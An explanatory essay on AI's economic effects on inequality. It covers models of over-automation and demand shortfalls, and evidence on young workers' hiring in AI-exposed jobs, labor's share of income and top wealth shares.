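Saving more doesn't help a firm with no customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers also buy its products, so each layoff saves money for the firm that makes it but reduces every firm's sales.

In a hypothetical industry of seven firms, a worker costs $100 and AI does the same task for $30, so a firm saves $70 by switching. The worker replaces 30% of the lost pay with other income and would have spent half of the $70 still missing on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 of sales, but the firm that made the layoff loses only $5, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

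Fitting AI into a business also costs money. Suppose this cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone automates every task that costs less than $65 to integrate. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and automate only the tasks that cost less than $35 to integrate. The table shows the results for every $100 that a firm originally paid in wages.

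| | Tasks automated | Workers' income | Change in the firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm automates | 0% | $100.00 | $0 |
| Firms decide together | 35% | $75.50 | +$6.13 |
| Each firm decides alone | 65% | $54.50 | +$1.63 |

Workers lose from the extra automation, and so do the owners, whose gain shrinks by almost three-quarters. Firms that foresee this still automate too much, because a firm that holds back loses sales anyway when its rivals lay people off, and it also gives up the savings from automating. Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear all the lost sales and so automate 35% of tasks, while firms in an industry with very many competitors would automate almost 70%.

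Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. The standard remedy is a tax equal to that cost. Here the tax is $30 per automated task, which equals the sales that rivals lose, and it brings each firm's choice back to 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. As displaced workers found better jobs, the lost sales and the tax would both shrink. If the workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would then recommend a subsidy.

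Other policies hardly change the firms' decisions. A tax on profits does not change them, because the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. A universal basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. Even if firms gave all their profits to workers, automation would fall only from 65% of tasks to 61%.

The result is much less worrying for the whole economy than for one industry. In the main version of the model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem shrinks when owners spend some. Money that leaves one industry can also become sales in another. Most importantly, AI in this version produces exactly as much as the workers it replaces, so lower demand reduces the industry's prices but never its output. The model is a good argument that competing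 firms may automate too much, but it can't show that growth would end.

### Could a whole economy run out of buyers?

Imas starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and the owners buy only 200 items, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle.

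In Imas's simplest model, firms produce only what people buy:

output = basic spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

Basic spending is what people buy regardless of income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so the average amount spent from each extra dollar falls as income moves from workers to owners. Before AI, basic spending is 38 and output is 100. AI then makes goods 30% cheaper, but basic spending rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want.

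| Labor share | Average spending from an extra dollar | Output | Basic spending needed to keep output at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (before AI) | 62 cents | 100 | 38 |
| 45% | 51.5 cents | 82 | 48.5 |
| 5% | 23.5 cents | 52 | 76.5 |

The last row is Imas's own example, in which output falls by almost half. The middle row matches the labor share in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, but there GDP ends up 32% higher than without AI instead of 18% lower. In Imas's simple model, the money that owners don't spend drops out of the economy, whereas in Korinek and colleagues' model, higher returns lead investors to supply more capital.

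Imas then adds investment. Before AI, firms invest 15% of output. With a labor share of 5%, they would have to invest more than 50% to keep output at 100. Normally, when people save more than firms want to borrow, interest rates fall until firms borrow the rest. But rates can't fall far below zero. If firms still don't want to invest at that point, output falls to about 37.

Imas doesn't expect rising inequality to end the growth, because too many unlikely conditions would have to hold at once. AI would have to replace nearly all workers, owners would have to run out of things they want, and governments and central banks would have to do nothing about it. Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes a similar list from the investment firm Citadel, which adds the condition that investment would have to absorb almost none of the savings.

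The last condition is the hardest to believe. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas calls it crazy to imagine a singularity in which nobody wants to build more data centers. When Imas sent the essay to Philip Trammell, Trammell thought little of it because the conditions were so implausible, and Imas replied that this was the point. Patel introduces Imas as director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and Trammell as head of economics at Epoch, so both work for organizations close to the industry. But the argument doesn't rest on their authority, because companies are already borrowing heavily to build data centers, which is the opposite of a shortage of investment.

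It is harder to say whether rich people ever have enough. The price of artificial light fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s. People did not use 40,000 times as much light, but they found new things to buy, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Benzell asks whether a perfect virtual reality game might satisfy an owner completely. Imas doubts it, because people also want things that others can't have, and a company can always sell something more exclusive.

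These replies are strong against a permanent collapse and weaker against a slump lasting a few years. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. Those workers would cut their spending at once, while a new factory or power station takes years to build. Imas accepts that weak demand could keep output below what the technology allows even if growth never turns negative.

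### What owners would have to do with their income

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the owners. Suppose machines do almost all the work, owners receive 95% of income, and workers receive the other 5% and spend it all. As in Imas's example, the machines are worth three years of output, and replacing worn-out ones takes 15% of output a year. Output then grows about as fast as the stock of machines.

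| Share of their income that owners invest | Growth in machines per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | −5% |
| 16% | 0% |
| 30% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 20.3% |

If owners spent all their income, as old people do in *Robots Are Us*, the economy would shrink even if workers saved every dollar they earned. But if owners invested half their income, the economy would grow by almost 11% a year with the same extreme inequality. This is why Trammell and Korinek can find that full automation both raises growth and lowers labor's share of income.

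Some owners seem to prefer investing to spending. Patel's guests discuss Mark Zuckerberg, who keeps most of his wealth in Meta's shares rather than having the company pay it out for him to spend. If some people never tire of accumulating capital, the economy moves down the table as their share of wealth grows, so greater inequality could make growth faster. Imas adds that if they did tire of it, returns would fall and they would spend more. That spending could create work for people, but growth would be slower.

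Interest rates would help show which danger was closer, because a shortage of buyers would push them toward zero and a shortage of savings would push them very high. Benzell thinks high rates are more likely, but recent US real rates of about 2% fit neither pattern.

The remedies also differ. More income for people who spend it would help against a shortage of buyers, and more income for people who invest it would help against a shortage of savings. Imas therefore favors a public wealth fund that pays dividends to every citizen, who could spend some and invest some. But Benzell points out that a fund that paid out only in retirement would lead people to spend less now and might not solve weak demand. A wealth fund also takes years to build up, so it would do little for workers who lost their jobs within six months. Imas suggests that one way to cover that gap is a negative income tax, which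 guarantees everyone a minimum income from the day it becomes law.

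## Has AI widened inequality so far?

Most models of AI and inequality describe economies in which AI does far more work than it does today. The effects economists have measured so far are smaller and mixed. AI has helped weaker workers catch up in some jobs, but young people have found it harder to get the jobs that AI can do.

### Workers in the same job

Early experiments were encouraging for less skilled workers. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks and randomly chose half to use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Those who had done badly on an earlier task without AI gained the most.

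Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found a similar pattern in a real workplace. They studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled agents about 30% more. The best agents hardly got faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant was trained on successful past conversations, so it probably passed the best agents' methods on to everyone else.

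Other studies found the reverse. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. The findings may differ because a support agent can send a good suggested reply as is, whereas a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow.

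A well-known paper on materials scientists also reported that AI helped the best researchers most, but MIT announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data. The evidence that AI widens gaps between workers in the same job is therefore weaker than it looked in 2024.

All of these studies measure how much people produce or how well their businesses do, not what employers pay them. An employer can keep the whole gain from a faster worker. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that researchers in Denmark found AI changed people's tasks but had no detectable average effect on their earnings or hours.

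### How a job can become more equal and harder to get

Suppose the experienced agents at a support center each resolve three problems an hour and the beginners each resolve two. If AI raises the beginners to 2.5 an hour and does nothing for the experienced agents, the experienced agents go from being 50% more productive than the beginners to 20% more productive.

But four beginners can now do what five did, so the company would need 10% more problems to keep all ten agents busy. If customers don't bring more problems, the company can leave the next vacancy unfilled. A study of the remaining agents would then show only a narrower gap between them, because it would not include the person who wasn't hired.

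An AI tool can make workers in the same job more equally productive while reducing the number of those jobs. Studies of existing staff can't detect the lost jobs, so economists also have to look at hiring.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

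Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by 4%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed jobs in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would equal about 1% of all employment at these firms.

Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Basic pay hardly changed with exposure to AI, although the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

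Two studies from other countries look at hiring directly. The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris combined French administrative records with a survey of firms, and Statistics Canada used its monthly labor survey.

| Country and measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| US: employment of people aged 22 to 25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France: permanent hires aged 21 to 29, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −8% |
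| France: all hires aged 21 to 29, same period | −22% | +1% |
| Canada: monthly hiring rate, ages 15 to 29, 2022 to 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The French pattern resembles the American one. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent* reports that the difference in permanent hiring between the most and least exposed jobs was 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties and 3.8 points for people over 50. Permanent hiring of young software developers fell by 42%. According to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes*, the drop in exposed occupations means 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year.

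However, French firms also lost fewer young workers. The number of permanent contracts ending fell by 23% in exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the least exposed ones, so lower hiring did not reduce headcount by the same amount. Alliancy adds that among about 6,000 firms surveyed, the nearly 600 that use AI heavily cut hiring of young people more than the others but had no statistically significant fall in total employment. The survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap opened, so it can't show that AI use came before the gap.

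In Canada, by contrast, young people's hiring rate fell by about 6% in the jobs that AI could most easily replace and by about 18% in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew through December 2025 regardless of a job's exposure to AI.

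Part of this contrast may come from the age group. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) finds that Canada's weak youth job market mainly affects teenagers, whose unemployment rate was above 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers often work in shops and restaurants, where AI does little. If those jobs became scarce for other reasons, hiring in less exposed jobs would fall and hide any effect of AI on more exposed ones. The Bank of Canada also finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work. The Canadian study is good evidence that something other than AI is hurting young people, but weaker evidence that AI isn't hurting them too.

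### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

ChatGPT's effects are hard to separate from those of other changes around the time of its release. The US central bank had started raising interest rates eight months earlier, technology companies were ending a hiring boom, and many offices had switched to remote work.

Google economists blamed interest rates for the American gap (Fortune, 2026). But the industries that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups stays at about 18 percentage points. Their sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of rates on office work. Still, the gap kept widening after rates began to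 fall.

Over-hiring explains more of the decline in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, their employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between 2022 and 2026, but it had been above 5% in 2020 and 2021. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations hardly changes the American result, so a correction in the technology industry can't fully explain the decline.

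Remote work could also make beginners less attractive to employers, because beginners learn from colleagues nearby. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research finding that working from home weakens firms' incentive to hire young people. In the payroll records, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles, find a much larger reduction. The French researchers suggest that the two causes may be connected, because remote work led companies to write down their procedures, which made the work easier to automate later.

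Education is the alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree cuts the American gap from 18 points to 9, or from 19 to 6 with a larger set of firms. If the pandemic damaged the skills of recent graduates, the smaller figures are better estimates of AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge people learn from books, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

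Another problem is that the payroll sample contains mostly larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is more than 20 points in both. They disagree mostly in education, health and public administration, and changes to the survey's population estimates may explain some of the disagreement.

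The best evidence that AI has reduced young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second, and the effect of automation shrinks steadily with age. The decline was also sharpest in states where people use Claude most. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this combination. But people may also automate most in jobs that were already in decline, so AI is a likely contributor, though the finding does not show how much it contributed.

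Firms' own explanations are less helpful, because France's Treasury, DG Trésor, notes that some companies use AI as a cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), a European Central Bank blog post, describes a survey of 5,000 firms in which companies that use AI hire more people overall. Firms that use AI mainly to cut labor costs hire less, but Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that only 15% of AI users give this as a reason. The extra hiring isn't necessarily an effect of AI, because growing companies have more money to spend on AI and more vacancies to fill. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, but finds that older workers are gaining jobs in AI-related fields while younger ones lose them.

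Together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs in the United States and France. The effect could be a few percent or close to the full 19%.

The effect of AI job losses on pay inequality depends on which jobs are lost, and the most exposed jobs differ between countries. In the United States they pay more than average, so losing them could make pay more equal while hurting the people who hoped to get them. In France they are mostly clerical. Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés* reports that administrative and commercial staff in company management earn about €13 an hour after deductions, compared with nearly €30 for managers, whose work is less exposed. Women hold 63% of the most exposed jobs, though hiring has fallen equally for young men and women. If wages in these jobs fell along with hiring, France's pay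 gaps would widen.

### Labor's share of income

Workers received 53.0% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune reports is the lowest share since records began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab puts the share at 65% in the early 1950s, so most of the decline came long before generative AI. The 53.0% figure is lower than the 60% that Korinek and colleagues use for the whole economy, partly because it excludes government and nonprofit organizations, where wages make up most of the cost.

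The latest quarters are hard to compare because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) keeps revising its figures. It first reported 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, then 54.1%, 52.9% and 53.0% for the first three quarters of 2026, and each was a record low when first reported.

The official figures do allow a rough test of what pushed the share down. For small changes,

growth in labor's share = growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity − growth in prices

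where prices are those that businesses receive for what they produce. If AI let firms produce more with the same workers and keep the gains, productivity would run ahead of pay. If firms raised prices faster than wages, the share would fall even with no new technology. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and cover all private businesses, including farms.

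| Period | Hourly pay | Productivity | Prices | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 compared with 2024 | +4.5% | +2.2% | +2.4% | −0.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | +3.6% | +2.1% | +4.7% | −3.2% |

Labor's share hardly moved in 2025, although AI was spreading quickly. It then fell by about 3%, or 1.7 percentage points, in a year when productivity grew no faster than before but prices rose twice as fast. Inflation accounts for most of the change. AI could have contributed to that inflation, since a shortage of chips lets their makers charge more, but that would be different from machines replacing workers.

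No one has yet isolated AI's part in this fall. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue equals about 0.3% of US output, so even if all of it had previously gone to American workers, labor's share would be only 0.3 points lower. That share fell by about 0.7 points in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Firms might save far more on wages than they spend on AI, but most executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on employment. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI lowers labor's share by about 0.7 points by 2030, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from the share's ordinary movement.

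Individual industries may show an effect sooner. INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, gives the example of computer programming, where employment has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States while the value of the industry's output has risen. AI taking over programming work could explain this pattern, but so could a correction after years of over-hiring.

### Wealth and the AI share boom

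AI has probably had its largest measurable effect on inequality through share prices, which determine much of the wealth of the rich. According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of all household wealth, around $55 trillion, in the third quarter of 2025. That was the highest share since the series began in 1989, when it was about 23%.

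Most of that rise came before ChatGPT, but AI has pushed in the same direction. If enthusiasm for AI added $10 trillion to the value of households' shares, the richest 1%, who own 54% of company shares, gained $5.4 trillion. Without the $10 trillion, their share of all wealth would have been about 30.3%, 1.4 points lower. An effect of this size is plausible, because $10 trillion is less than a third of the rise in households' financial assets since ChatGPT appeared.

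The calculation doesn't show how much of the rise in share prices AI caused. Company profits also grew, and investors might have bought other shares without the AI boom. The calculation also probably understates the gains of founders and early employees, because statisticians find it hard to value private companies.

Gains in share prices can also disappear quickly. If investors decided that AI companies would earn less than expected, the richest households would lose the most in dollars, and their share of wealth would fall. A crash that caused a recession would also reduce wages and pensions, so people who owned no shares could end up worse off too.

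### Incomes of different countries

There is much less evidence about inequality between countries. Countries use AI at very different rates, but so far the clearest effects on national income come from making AI equipment. Taiwan's economy grew more than 8% in 2025, its fastest pace in 15 years, largely because it exports chips and servers for data centers.

The United States has gained from the building boom too. If AI investment accounted for about a third of US growth in the year to September 2026, it added about 0.8 percentage points. That is a large part of the gap between American and European growth, but the United States also grew faster than Europe before the boom.

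Poorer countries could lose income if AI took over the call-center and programming work they sell abroad. The French and American hiring figures suggest that this work is exposed to AI, but a fall in hiring at home doesn't show what happens to foreign suppliers. A company might cut contracts abroad first, or use AI to send more work to cheaper countries. Data on service exports would help to show which is happening, but analysts would also have to separate the effects of AI from those of exchange rates and demand in rich countries.

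### A single shift or a growing gap?

Jackson and Kanik's model predicts a gap that keeps growing as AI improves. A rise in inequality that then leveled off would not support that prediction.

The American hiring gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, but a single drop in hiring would also make the gap widen for years, even if hiring fell no further. People stay in the 22-to-25 age group for four years, so each year a quarter of the group ages out and a smaller number of new recruits replaces them. Employment in the group keeps falling until everyone in it has entered since the drop.

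The table compares two simple paths that both match the July 2025 figure. In each, young people enter exposed jobs at 22, and hiring for those jobs starts to fall relative to other jobs when ChatGPT is released.

| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Gap in July 2025 | Gap in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 15% | 19% |
| Falls once by 22% | 15% | 20% |
| Falls by a further 17 points every year | 15% | 27% |

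The measured gap is much closer to the path with a single drop in hiring. Two observations can't prove this, and the calculation ignores people who start later or change jobs, but the figures so far don't suggest that hiring is getting steadily worse. If there was only one drop, the gap should level off at a little over 20% around the end of 2026. If it is still widening in 2028, hiring must have fallen again.

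Labor's share of income and top wealth shares don't show AI-driven compounding either. Labor's share was flat in 2025 and then fell with inflation. The richest 1%'s share of wealth has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point a year since 1989. A boom in AI stocks would add to that increase only while those stocks kept rising faster than other assets.

A single drop in hiring could still widen pay gaps later. People who can't get a first job at 23 won't have seven years of experience at 30, so firms may find fewer experienced workers and pay them more. Those who missed out would earn less for years, even if hiring recovered. The current studies are too early to measure these effects, which would appear in the pay of workers in their thirties.
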